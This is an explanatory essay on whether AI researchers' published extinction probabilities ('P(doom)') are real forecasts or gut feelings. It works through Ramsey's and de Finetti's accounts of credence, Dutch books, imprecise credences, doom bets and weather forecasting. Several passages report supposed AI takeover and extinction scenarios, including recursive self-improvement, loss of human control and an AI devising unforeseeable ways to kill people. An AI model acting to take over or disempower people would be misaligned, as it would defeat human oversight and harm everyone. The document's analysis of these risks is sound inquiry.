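# Extinction probabilities from AI researchers: scientific forecasts or subjective feeling?

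## The numbers AI researchers give and the dispute about them

Some AI researchers and executives put a percentage on the chance that artificial intelligence will kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future. People in the field call this figure P(doom), short for "probability of doom". Published figures range from 0% to 99.99%. Newspapers print them and politicians react to them, but critics deny that they are scientific forecasts, and some of the people who give the numbers agree with the critics.

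Evan Hubinger, who leads work at the AI company Anthropic on getting AI systems to behave as people intend (alignment science), set off the current argument with an estimate he gave in September 2026. He was replying to Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). Hours earlier, Coxon had written on X that the technology's own makers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but he gave no number. Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?* has the fullest text of Hubinger's reply. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He gave his own estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for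 aligning superintelligence (AI that far outstrips people) and was not clearly on track to find one.

Hubinger's post puts the chance that AI will kill all humans by roughly September 2036 at "more than 10%". That figure is only a lower bound, which both 11% and 90% would satisfy, and the post doesn't explain how he arrived at it. He was speaking for himself, and Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that Anthropic has assigned no such probability. His estimate concerns systems that nobody has built yet, and he rates the risk from present models as low. In a follow-up quoted in Western Standard's *Anthropic AI researcher warns 'AI could kill all humans' within 'next decade'*, he explained that he worries about "superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement", where AI systems build ever more capable successors with little human help.

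The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to write "P(doom)", in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a discussion site of the rationalist community, whose members like to attach probabilities to their beliefs. The term remained insiders' shorthand until 2023, when it reached the general public after OpenAI released GPT-4 and well-known scientists began to warn about AI. That year the New York Times called it a "morbid new statistic". Shendruk (2026) quotes this phrase in *Stop trusting the extinction math* and objects to the word "statistic".

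A probability is a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain) that states how likely something is, often written as a percentage. Extinction is the death of all humans. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of a book that predicts this outcome, insists on the literal sense in a CNN story that Scripps News carried: "the last human drawing the last breath". An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as lasting disempowerment, in which people live on but no longer decide anything important. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. A model-based forecast is a probability that someone computes by a stated procedure from data and a model that others can run and check.

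Hubinger's phrase "I personally think" shows that his figure is a credence, or personal degree of belief. The dispute is over how much weight a credence deserves on the question of extinction from AI.

### How far the figures differ

Most of the figures in the table were collected in Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), published the day after Hubinger's post. Geoffrey Hinton won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning, and his figure comes from Magyar Nemzet's *A mesterséges intelligencia a következő harminc évben kiirthatja az emberiséget* (2024), a Hungarian account of a Guardian report. Jensen Huang gave his in an interview for CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*.

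| Who | When | Figure | Outcome and deadline, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia | September 2026 | 0% | The end of the world in 2030 |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | 2026 | No number: "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "Doom", not specified |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade |
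| Geoffrey Hinton, University of Toronto | December 2024 | 10–20% | Human extinction within three decades |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | By September 2025 | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome, no deadline |
| Elon Musk, chief executive of SpaceX and Tesla | Undated | Around 20% | "Doom", not specified |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | Undated | 99.99% | "Doom", not specified |

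LeCun also used to give a number. In April 2024 he put the chance below 0.01%, and Yampolskiy's figure is about ten thousand times higher. But the figures in the table do not all refer to the same outcome. As Scribner notes, some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. Amodei and Hubinger, who are colleagues, may not agree even though their figures of 10–25% and "over 10%" are close, since many outcomes that Amodei would call catastrophic would leave people alive.

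Hinton has often given similar numbers for different outcomes. In December 2024 he gave a 10–20% chance of extinction within thirty years. In an interview that Fortune reported, he gave the same range for the chance that AI systems "will take over". He gave it again for the chance that "they'll wipe us out" when talking to the podcaster Steven Bartlett, according to a transcript on The Singju Post. In a conversation summarised in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he gave 20% for catastrophic harm within twenty years. These cannot all be careful estimates of the different outcomes. Some takeovers would leave survivors, so one would expect the number for takeover to be noticeably higher than the number for extinction by takeover, unless Hinton thinks takeover nearly always leads to extinction. In June 2024 he said that his own independent impression was above 50%, and that he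 came down to 10–20% only after allowing for what other people think.

Hinton does not claim to be measuring anything, so none of this would embarrass him much. He told CNN in August 2026, in remarks that Scribner quotes, that anyone who offers such a probability "is really just making a wild guess" and is "just giving you their gut feeling". He also called the number "just gut" to Bartlett and a "wild guess" in the interview that Fortune reported.

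He does defend the rough size of the number. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that on the BBC's Newsnight, the day after Hubinger's post, he said 10% within a decade seemed to him "not an unreasonable estimate", though nobody knew how to give a sensible one, and that it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%. His reason was that humanity has never before made beings that may soon be smarter than itself. In the interview that Fortune reported, he argued similarly that the chance of takeover is very likely above 1% and very likely below 99%, and said that "pretty much all the experts can agree on that". LeCun and Yampolskiy do not agree, if they count as experts. If the argument works, it gives a reason to reject extreme estimates such as 0.01%, but no particular reason to prefer 10% to 40%.

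### What critics and defenders hold

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the critics' case most fully in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They write that if they announced an 80% probability that aliens would land within ten years, readers would rightly ask for the evidence, because a probability isn't credible on its own. People forget this because most of the probabilities they see, such as an insurer's, come from some method, and they get into the habit of trusting even those that don't.

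Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways for a forecaster to persuade a sceptic: citing the record of similar past cases, deducing the number from a theory they both accept, or offering a personal judgment and asking the sceptic to trust it. For AI extinction they find no similar enough cases and no good enough theory, leaving only judgment, which they discuss under the heading "Subjective probabilities are feelings dressed up as numbers". On their account, a judgment still needs cases or theory behind it, even though the forecaster doesn't have to show them.

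Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments acting on extinction forecasts. They do not object to the forecasts as an academic exercise, and they allow that companies and other private decision makers may find them useful. But they argue that a state that restricts people, for instance by limiting the open release of AI models, owes them reasons they can examine, and "a forecaster's judgment was 10%" is not such a reason. When they reissued the essay in October 2026, they added that putting numbers on forecasts is generally good, and that Narayanan advises a panel that collects experts' forecasts about AI. They do not accuse the forecasters of intending to mislead anyone, but they think the extinction numbers are misleading.

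Other critics focus on how the public interprets such a figure. The software engineer Gold (2026) writes in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that most non-technical people take "10%" from Anthropic's head of alignment science for an expert estimate, although no established field has a record of predicting AI-caused extinctions. Shendruk calls the number "a hunch with a percent sign" and says that it rests on the speaker's reputation, where a real statistic would rest on data. Huang made the same point about Hinton in October 2026: "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific" (Geo News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather'*, 2026). That is true, but it applies at least as much to Huang's own 0%. He offered no model for it, zero is a bolder claim than 10% because it rules out extinction entirely, and his company sells the chips the industry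 runs on. Hinton replied that nobody can accurately calculate the risk of a technology that has never existed before, which is also correct and counts against both men's numbers.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, has a different objection. "Scientific claims require falsifiability precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments," she told CNN in the story that Scripps News carried; one has to be able to prove or disprove them. Taken strictly, her standard is too demanding for probabilities in general. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain and the day stays dry, that doesn't refute the forecast, and we can judge the forecaster's accuracy only over many days. Human extinction can happen only once, so we can't test estimates of its probability the same way. If humanity still exists in September 2036, that won't refute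 Hubinger's estimate that the chance was above 10%, and if humanity is extinct, nobody will be left to check it.

Khlaaf's objection is stronger against the account of how extinction would happen than against the number itself. When asked how software would kill eight billion people, Soares replied that the specific route hardly matters, because an AI that had improved itself far beyond human ability would find methods that people cannot foresee. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, calls this "handwaving". He says it is fine in casual conversation, but a basis for legislation has to include a chain of physical evidence and measurable consequences. The two sides disagree about whether the lack of a specific mechanism should lower the estimate. Soares has a point that a weaker player seldom foresees the move that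 beats it. But his argument means that no obstacle a critic names, such as the difficulty of making a virus or the security of a nuclear site, can count against the prediction, which is what Khlaaf means by the comparison with religion.

Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who has written a book about prediction, writes in a passage that The Irish Times quotes that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless", which suggests to her that we can learn little about the world from them. Her inference is partly sound. If two people give 0.01% and 99.99% for the same event, at least one of them is badly wrong, and a listener who can't tell which learns very little from either. But the disagreement doesn't show that everyone is equally ignorant. LeCun's low figure rests on a belief, which Hinton described to Bartlett, that people will build these machines to be obedient and so stay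 in charge of them, and one can argue about that belief on its merits. Véliz herself says in the same passage that forecasters with good records, whose estimates were low, are probably nearer the truth.

Those who defend giving a number point out that people have to decide what to do about AI before the evidence is in, and Narayanan and Kapoor grant that by the time there is concrete evidence it may be too late. Hinton said in an interview, reported in Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*, that nobody would board a bus if told it had a 10% chance of crashing, and that "the point of giving numbers is to say this is a serious risk". A critic can answer that the estimate for a bus could be checked against crash records. But a passenger would probably also get off if a mechanic said "I can't prove it, but I'd put the brakes failing at one in ten", and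 would be right to if the mechanic knew brakes. Gold and Shendruk doubt that anyone knows AI the way a mechanic knows brakes.

Another argument for giving a number is accountability. Coxon's statement that AI "could kill us all" is compatible with nearly any probability, so it is hard to disagree with and hard to hold against him later. Hubinger's "more than 10% within the next decade" is specific enough that a colleague can ask why it is not 2% or what would lower it, and can notice if it changes next year. On this view, a credence is a legitimate way to report uncertainty as long as nobody takes it for a measurement, and stating one is more candid than saying "a real possibility" and leaving the listener to guess. The condition about measurement matters, because some newspapers have since changed Hubinger's deadline to 2030.

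Much of this dispute fails to separate what a number means, how someone produced it, and whether anyone can check it. The meaning of Hinton's 10–20% is unclear because it covers takeover in one interview and extinction in another. "Gut feeling" and "feelings dressed up as numbers" describe how he arrived at it. Khlaaf is asking for a check. How a number was produced does not settle whether it can be checked against outcomes, as two examples that Narayanan and Kapoor use for other purposes show. Kentucky Derby odds may rest only on a tipster's judgment, but a few seasons of races will show whether the tipster is any good. The probability of a catastrophic asteroid impact comes from physics and a long record of smaller impacts, and anyone competent can redo the calculation, but no one will live long enough to compare it with the number of large impacts. Hinton's admission that he is guessing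 therefore leaves open whether people who guess in this way tend to guess well. A better method would still leave no way to test the result against repeated outcomes, since there is only one Earth.

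## What a subjective credence is and how it differs from a feeling

Hinton calls his own figure a gut feeling, and critics describe such figures in much the same way. But in "Truth and Probability", written in 1926, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey argued that the strength of a belief is not the intensity of a feeling of conviction. He thought equating the two was inconvenient, because it is hard to put numbers on the intensity of feelings, and also false, because our firmest beliefs often come with almost no feeling: "no one feels strongly about things he takes for granted". A commuter on a bridge feels nothing about whether it will hold, yet he is far surer that it will than an excited football fan is that his team will win.

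Ramsey proposed to measure a belief by how far a person would act on it. He imagines a traveller at a crossroads who thinks, without being certain, that he has picked the right road, and who sees someone across the fields he could ask. Suppose the wrong road would delay him by an hour, and he would spend at most 12 minutes going to ask. Walking on without asking delays him, on average, by an hour multiplied by the chance that he is wrong. His 12-minute limit therefore implies that he puts that chance at 12/60, or 20%, and his degree of belief in his road is 80%. Ramsey's general formula is p = 1 − f/(r − w), where f is the disadvantage of going to ask, r the value of reaching the right place and w the value of reaching the wrong one. The traveller can have this degree of belief without feeling anything about the road or ever having thought of a number.

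A bet measures belief in the same way, with money in place of minutes. Ramsey thought betting was a sound but rough measure, because a dollar means less to a rich man than to a poor one and some people like to gamble. By 1929, in *Probability and Partial Belief*, he had moved further from psychology and treated subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility (the value of each possible result, weighted by its probability).

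The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently developed a similar theory and stated it more provocatively. "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST", he wrote in the preface to his 1974 treatise, which Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part III)* reprints with comments. He classed belief in objective probabilities with belief in fairies and witches. On his view, there is no true chance of extinction for Hubinger to estimate, only the uncertainty of people with incomplete knowledge. That uncertainty may concern the future, a forgotten past, or the digits of π from the 2001st onwards, which are fixed and can be worked out by anyone with a computer.

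To find out someone's credence in an event, de Finetti asks her to name a price for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. Another person then decides whether she must buy or sell at that price, so she has a reason to name one she considers fair. If she names $10, her credence is 10%. In *La prévision* (1937), de Finetti thought it "trivial and obvious" that bets reveal beliefs in this way. He later became less sure, partly because the presence of another bettor can give people a reason to hide what they think. Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti’s instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, argues that de Finetti always meant the bet to measure an opinion a person already has, as a thermometer measures temperature, and not to define it.

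### Coherence and the sure loss

A forecaster might give 10% to human extinction by 2050 and 8% to human extinction by 2100, an easy slip if she answers the two questions on different days. By de Finetti's rule, she should be willing to buy a ticket for $10 that pays $100 if extinction comes by 2050, and to sell one for $8 that pays $100 if it comes by 2100. These trades leave her $2 down. If someone outside the world could settle both bets, she would still be $2 down if extinction came by 2050, because the two payouts would cancel, or if it had not come by 2100, because neither ticket would pay. If it came between those dates, she would owe $100 on the ticket she sold and collect nothing on the one she bought, for a total loss of $102.

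| Outcome | The ticket she bought | The ticket she sold | Her total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2050 | She receives $100 | She pays $100 | −$2 |
| Extinction between 2050 and 2100 | Worthless | She pays $100 | −$102 |
| No extinction by 2100 | Worthless | She pays nothing | −$2 |

She loses in every case. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and they call credences coherent if nobody can make a Dutch book against them. To be coherent, credences have to obey the ordinary rules of probability: they lie between 0 and 1, a certainty gets 1, and the credence that one of two incompatible events will happen is the sum of the credences in each. The forecaster broke these rules by giving extinction by 2050 a higher credence than extinction by 2100, even though any extinction by 2050 is also an extinction by 2100.

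She could decline to bet. Many philosophers have complained that the prospect of losing money gives her a practical reason to be coherent but shows little about whether her beliefs are any good as beliefs. In 1998 James Joyce, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, offered a reason that doesn't depend on betting. A credence's error can be measured as the square of its distance from the truth, where the truth is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the forecaster replaces her 10% and 8% with 9% and 9%, her total error falls in all three rows of the table: from 1.6564 to 1.6562 in the first, from 0.8564 to 0.8362 in the second, and from 0.0164 to 0.0162 in the third. She doesn't need to know anything about AI to make this improvement. Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is closer to the truth whatever happens. His argument suits extinction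 better than the betting argument does, since it doesn't require anyone to survive to settle a bet.

Coherence governs how a person's credences fit together but barely limits where they start. A person who gives 0.01% to extinction by 2100 and a person who gives 90% can both be coherent, as long as neither gives extinction by 2050 a higher probability than their own figure for 2100. *Not Even Wrong*, a Cosmos Institute essay against P(doom), makes this its central complaint. In its example, one person gives 95% and another gives 50%, and the rules of coherence can't settle who is right because neither figure violates them.

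People with such different credences can still disagree widely after both respond correctly to the same evidence. Bayes' rule for updating multiplies a person's odds by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose both people see something that they agree is ten times more likely if AI is going to kill everyone than if it isn't. The credence of 0.01% rises to about 0.1%, and the credence of 90% to about 99%. To reach 90%, the sceptic would need evidence about 90,000 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false.

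The philosopher Alan Hájek, whom Berkovitz quotes, says that followers of de Finetti thereby permit states of belief "that we would normally call crazy". Berkovitz thinks this misreads de Finetti, who also wanted people to reach their probabilities by rigorous reasoning from all the information they have. Berkovitz's reading seems right, but the difficulty remains, because rigour can't be checked with arithmetic as the coherence of two credences can. LeCun and Yampolskiy would presumably both say that they had reasoned carefully.

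### Bets on the end of the world

The bets described so far depend on an imaginary paymaster. In reality, a ticket that pays $100 if humans go extinct is worthless, because its holder won't be alive to collect. Someone who is 90% sure of extinction should pay nothing for it, and so should someone who finds the idea absurd. Both should pay close to $100 for a ticket that pays $100 if humans survive, because money is useful to them only if they live. If credences were just betting prices, every sensible person would have a credence of zero in extinction.

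Another problem for de Finetti's theory is that, according to Berkovitz, he assigned probabilities only to events that someone can verify. No human could verify extinction, though survivors could verify survival, so de Finetti might not have allowed extinction a probability. Berkovitz's reading of the bet as a measuring instrument, like a thermometer, helps somewhat. If a bet only measures an opinion, its failure in this case doesn't show that there was no opinion to measure.

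Decision analysts often measure a belief by comparing an event with a lottery that has known odds. In principle, this works even for extinction, where nobody would be left to collect on a bet. Suppose humanity faces two independent dangers: AI, and a draw from an urn of 100 balls, 5 of them black, in which drawing a black ball kills everyone. You can remove one danger. If you would rather remove AI, you think it is more than 5% likely to kill everyone, and we could narrow down your figure by changing the number of black balls. How bad you think extinction is doesn't affect your choice, because both dangers would cause it. Nobody can stage this choice, so it measures only what people say they would do, but it gives "10%" a meaning that doesn't depend on how anyone feels.

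The economist Bryan Caplan thinks real bets are possible too, provided the optimist pays first. He made one with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has long predicted that AI will destroy humanity. Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control hasn't ended the world before 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2017). Caplan wins if biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth" then. Yudkowsky gains something if he is right, because he can spend the $100 before the world ends.

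Yudkowsky pays back double unless the world ends, so taking the bet implies a credence of at least 50% only if a dollar in 2030 is worth as much to him as a dollar in 2017. If he discounts later dollars by 2% a year, he breaks even at a credence of about 35%, and at 4% a year he breaks even at about 17%. At 5.5% a year, $100 doubles over the thirteen years anyway, so the bet is worth taking at any credence above zero. Caplan saw this and described the bet as mainly one on real interest rates staying below 5.5%. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan, such as a mortgage, which would also go unpaid if the world ended.

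Sumner's question is more damaging than it looks. Suppose Yudkowsky could borrow $100 from a bank until 2030. He would have to repay either the bank or Caplan only if the world survived, so his credence in doom reduces the expected cost of both repayments in the same proportion and doesn't affect which he should choose. Someone with easy access to credit should therefore take the option with the smaller repayment, whether he thinks doom is certain or ridiculous. The same reasoning applies to Caplan, who could have invested his $100 elsewhere.

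Yudkowsky said in the comments that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view about 2030. He had just lost two bets of several thousand dollars, one on the board game Go and one on the 2016 presidential election, while Caplan kept winning his. He asked to bet on doom to exploit Caplan's knack for winning bets. He allowed that readers might infer something from his first thought, that a world still intact in 2030 was the most he could reasonably ask for. But the bet was partly a joke, so it would be a mistake to infer a careful probability from its terms.

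In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports a second bet of the same form. He paid Greg Colburn $250, and Colburn owes him $500, again adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. The money now doubles in less than four years, so Colburn is paying more than 18% a year above inflation. However pessimistic he is, a cheaper loan would still have been a better deal if he could get one. So either he couldn't, or he was willing to pay extra for something else, such as showing publicly that he stands by his view. That willingness would be some evidence that he is sincere, but we can't infer from it whether his credence is 40% or 95%.

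Caplan adds that he has never met a pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the last years, and that they obviously would if they took their view seriously. This is a fair objection to someone who puts extinction before 2030 at 90%. It is much weaker against Hubinger's figure. Someone who gives 10% to extinction within a decade still sees a 90% chance of having to repay his debts, and the risk makes him discount the future by only about one extra percentage point a year. Most people wouldn't notice such a change in a friend's spending. A pessimist may also care more about preventing the disaster than about enjoying the years before it, and would then want money for prevention.

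### Whether a single number is too exact

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty, a distinction that many critics of P(doom) still use. Risk covers situations such as roulette, where one can calculate the odds, and uncertainty covers those where too little is known to do so. Knight thought that the two differ in kind, and that treating uncertainty as if it were risk is a mistake.

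In a 1937 article defending his *General Theory*, John Maynard Keynes wrote that roulette was not uncertain in his sense and that the weather was only moderately so. But for the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years' time or the obsolescence of a new invention, he saw "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". AI extinction belongs in the second group if anything does, since it combines a new invention with a long delay. Keynes added that people have to act anyway, and that they manage partly by behaving as if they had done the calculation.

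His examples are less alike than he suggested, though. War in Europe was two years away when he wrote, and a well-informed diplomat could surely have judged its likelihood better than a coin toss. The diplomat could not have calculated a probability, but that doesn't mean every estimate would have been equally good.

Followers of Ramsey and de Finetti answer Knight by appealing to betting odds. *De Finetti on Uncertainty*, a paper written for the Cambridge Journal of Economics, explains that their approach makes risk and uncertainty indistinguishable, because one can get a person's probability for any event from the odds at which she would bet on it, whether the bet is on roulette or on copper. This answer is good for copper but shakier for extinction, because we can't get the odds at which people would bet on extinction and have to use the imaginary urn instead.

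The urn also shows how a single number may be too exact. Someone worried about AI might clearly prefer to remove the AI danger if the urn had 1 black ball, and to remove the urn if it had 60, but be torn if it had 10. If she were torn because her credence was exactly 10%, an eleventh black ball should make her choose to remove the urn, but it probably wouldn't. She may have no settled preference anywhere between, say, 4 and 30 black balls.

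Joyce and other philosophers describe such a person as having an imprecise credence. They represent her opinion by a set of probability assignments and treat her as believing only what all of them agree on. On this view, thin evidence doesn't justify a single figure. If all she knows is that AI might go badly and might not, picking 12% over 17% would imply knowledge she doesn't have. A range such as Hinton's 10–20% can at least express this kind of opinion, though 10 points looks narrow for what he calls a wild guess.

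The blogger Scott Alexander takes the opposite view in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He compares a fair coin with one that you suspect is biased, without knowing to which side. Your probability of heads is 50% for both, although you know far more about the fair coin. He says a probability describes the balance between outcomes, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports it can ask. Although he doesn't say so, you can judge how firm a probability is by asking how far new evidence would move it. After ten heads in a row, the fair coin is still at 50%. If you began by thinking every possible bias equally likely, your probability of heads for the other coin is now 11/12, or about 92%.

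Adam Elga, a philosopher at Princeton, argued in 2010 that credences have to be sharp, meaning single numbers rather than ranges. Suppose a person's credence in some claim runs from 10% to 80%. Someone offers her bet A, which loses her $10 if the claim is true and wins her $15 if it is false. Right afterwards he offers her bet B, which wins her $15 if the claim is true and loses her $10 if it is false. Taking both would earn her $5 for certain, so it seems foolish to turn both down. Yet her range gives her no firm reason to take either, because bet A has an expected loss of $5 at 80% and bet B has an expected loss of $7.50 at 10%. A person with a single number always has reason to take at least one of the bets, since A is favourable for anyone below 60% and B for anyone above 40%.

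Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele replied in 2014 that someone with imprecise credences can still make sensible sequences of choices, and that Elga demands too much of her. If she knows that both bets are coming, she can compare whole plans and rule out refusing both, because accepting both is better. Elga had considered answers like this and disliked them. When bet B arrives, bet A is in the past, and he didn't see why a refused offer should affect whether B is a good bet now. But people do let earlier choices count when they are partway through a plan, and that isn't clearly irrational. If B comes as a surprise, refusing both was bad luck. Elga seems to establish at most that she should act as if she had one number, and he doesn't help her find out which number that is.

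### Events that happen only once

A frequentist holds that a probability is how often something happens in a long run of repeated cases, and therefore that it makes no sense to give one for human extinction or a particular election. Alexander's essay argues against this position, starting from ordinary language. Nobody objects if a space agency's expert says that landing on Mars by 2050 is very unlikely. But a trip to Pluto by 2050 is also very unlikely, and so is one to the Andromeda galaxy, which would require breaking the known laws of physics. Speakers need more grades than "unlikely" and "very unlikely", and percentages provide a hundred grades that everybody understands.

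Alexander then explains what makes some numbers better than others. Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters, might put the chance that Congress will impeach a president at 17%. He points out that events to which the team gives 17% happen about 17% of the time, that other good forecasters would reach a similar number, and that the number changes with the news as it should. An oil trader who used it would do better than one who picked a number at random. If somebody insists that it isn't a real probability, Alexander is happy to call it a "shmrobability" and use it in the same way. His own estimate of the chance that AI will destroy all humans before 2100 is 20%.

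This is convincing about impeachment, but most of what makes 17% a good number there is missing in the case of AI. Nobody has a record of forecasting extinctions, and well-informed people don't give similar estimates. Alexander grants that people hold their probabilities about AI more lightly, but thinks a number is still the best way to express a lightly held opinion. Cosmos Institute objects that "shmrobability" lets people treat the figure as both a rough heuristic and a serious input to policy. It says that if the figure is a rough heuristic, people should stop multiplying it by billions of lives to decide how to spend money, and if it is a serious input to policy, it should meet serious standards. The objection is fair, but it concerns how people use the number, and someone could give 20% as her honest opinion while refusing to use it in such calculations.

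Complete ignorance doesn't favour any particular probability, so one of Alexander's arguments fails. He says that a person who knows nothing about whether AI can destroy the world should give it 50%, and that anyone who finds this absurd must know something after all. But the number depends on how one divides up the possibilities. If they are "extinction by 2100" and "no extinction by 2100", ignorance gives extinction 50%. If they are "by 2050", "between 2050 and 2100" and "not by 2100", the same ignorance gives extinction by 2100 a probability of 67%. Alexander doesn't need the argument, because, as he says, nobody is completely ignorant here. Most technologies haven't destroyed the world, and AI is more likely to do so than a trivial invention is.

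Alexander's argument about what it means to cite somebody's number is stronger. Some people complain that "Yoshua Bengio says 20%" (Bengio is one of the most prominent AI scientists) doesn't answer an argument. Alexander replies that it is the same sort of remark as "climatologists believe global warming is real". Someone who cites Bengio's number is reporting what a knowledgeable person concluded after weighing the arguments, and anyone who wants the arguments can read them. The comparison makes P(doom) look a little more authoritative than it is, since climatologists agree with one another more than AI researchers do.

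Narayanan and Kapoor mostly accept the principle. In the reading list to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they recommend Alexander's essay and say that they "largely agree" with it. They object on empirical grounds that existing forecasts of AI extinction are extremely unreliable and lack justification, though this could in theory change. So their heading about feelings dressed up as numbers is a criticism of those forecasts, not a theory of what subjective probabilities are. Ramsey's remark that nobody feels strongly about what he takes for granted would refute such a theory.

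### Telling a credence from a mood

A person can say "10%" because the news was bad this week. If the number is a credence, her other opinions and her choices should fit it. If she gives more than 10% to extinction by 2036, she must give at least as much to extinction by 2100, and less than 90% to anyone being alive in 2036. If she also thinks that only superintelligence could kill everyone, she must give more than 10% to superintelligence by 2036. If she gave that only 5%, she would have to change one of her three opinions, and if she saw no need to, the original 10% was not constraining her other opinions. She should also prefer removing the AI danger to removing a 2% chance of extinction from another cause, and she would need a special reason to spend her working life on a danger she considers smaller.

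Someone who holds a credence can also say beforehand which way a piece of evidence would move it. Suppose a researcher's credence in extinction is 10%, and she thinks there is a 40% chance that an AI system will design a more capable successor without human help by 2030. If seeing this happen would raise her credence to 16%, then not seeing it must lower her credence to 6%, because her present credence has to equal the average of the two possible later ones, weighted by how likely each is: 0.4 × 16% + 0.6 × 6% = 10%. If she would raise her number after an alarming incident, and also after a few quiet years because she would assume the danger was hidden, her number is not a coherent credence. The same is true of an optimist who takes every failure of AI as proof that it is weak and every success as proof that it is under control.

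Narayanan and Kapoor think that little evidence could shift beliefs about AI extinction either way, and suspect that forecasts mostly reflect what forecasters already believed. Cosmos Institute rightly points out that researchers can measure how often present safety techniques fail but have no model for turning those measurements into a probability of extinction. The step from 10% to 16% in the example is itself a judgment, but she has made it in advance and in public, and could be embarrassed by it. People at 0.01% and 90% could do the same with the same sign. If all three named what would move them, they might find that they disagree about the sign as much as about extinction, and by 2030 they would know who had been right about the sign.

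## How a weather forecast earns its percentage

A single forecast of a 30% chance of rain is no easier to check than Hubinger's figure, because one day's weather can't refute it. People can still reasonably trust the forecast, partly because of how meteorologists arrive at it, but mostly because meteorologists check afterwards whether it rained.

### From observations to a percentage

A weather forecast starts with measurements of temperature, pressure, wind and humidity from satellites, balloons, aircraft, buoys and ground stations. A computer combines these with its previous forecast to estimate the current state of the whole atmosphere. The estimate always contains errors because the measurements leave wide gaps, particularly over the oceans.

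A model of the atmosphere then calculates how this starting state changes over time. A traditional model divides the air into a grid of boxes. It applies equations for how air, heat and moisture move to every box, a few minutes of weather at a time, until it has calculated tomorrow's weather.

A single run of the model gives one answer, such as rain in Leeds at four o'clock, but doesn't show how reliable that answer is. The atmosphere magnifies small differences, so a tiny error in the starting state can change whether a storm crosses Leeds or misses it some days later. Meteorologists therefore run the model many times, from slightly different starting states that all fit the measurements about equally well. They call the set of runs an ensemble. If 18 of an ensemble's 51 runs predict rain in Leeds tomorrow, the share of wet runs is 18/51, or about 35%.

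So far, the 35% describes only what happened in a computer simulation. In *Pay No Attention to the Model Behind the Curtain*, the Berkeley statistician Philip Stark (2022) warns against treating such a share as a probability. He argues that repeating a simulation with varied inputs only shows what follows from its builders' assumptions, and that "a histogram of model output is not a probability distribution". If a model produces drizzle too easily, all 51 runs will share that fault. Stark is writing about models with little tested connection to the world, and he excludes those that have passed empirical tests, as weather models have many times.

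Meteorologists also use the tests to correct the share of wet runs. They compare the model's past forecasts with the weather that followed, and they run the current model on dates from earlier years to get a longer record. Suppose this record contains 1,000 occasions on which about 35% of the runs were wet, and it rained on 300 of them. The next time about 35% of the runs are wet, the forecaster publishes 30%. Thomas Hamill of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) says such corrections aim to make the probabilities as sharp as possible, meaning close to 0% or 100%, while still matching how often it rains.

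The published percentage applies to a specific place and period, and to a specific definition of rain. In the United States, rain means at least a hundredth of an inch at a given point, usually within twelve hours. When the period ends, a rain gauge shows whether it rained, and the forecast and its outcome go into the record that meteorologists use to correct later forecasts.

### Models that learned the weather

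The forecasting model need not contain any equations of physics. On 1 July 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began running a machine-learned ensemble alongside its physics-based one (ECMWF, 2025). The machine-learned ensemble's 51 forecasts come from a neural network that has learned from past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another. The forecasts begin from slightly different starting states, which engineers make in the same way as for the physics-based ensemble, according to ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*. The network also adds random noise while it computes, which makes the forecasts diverge further.

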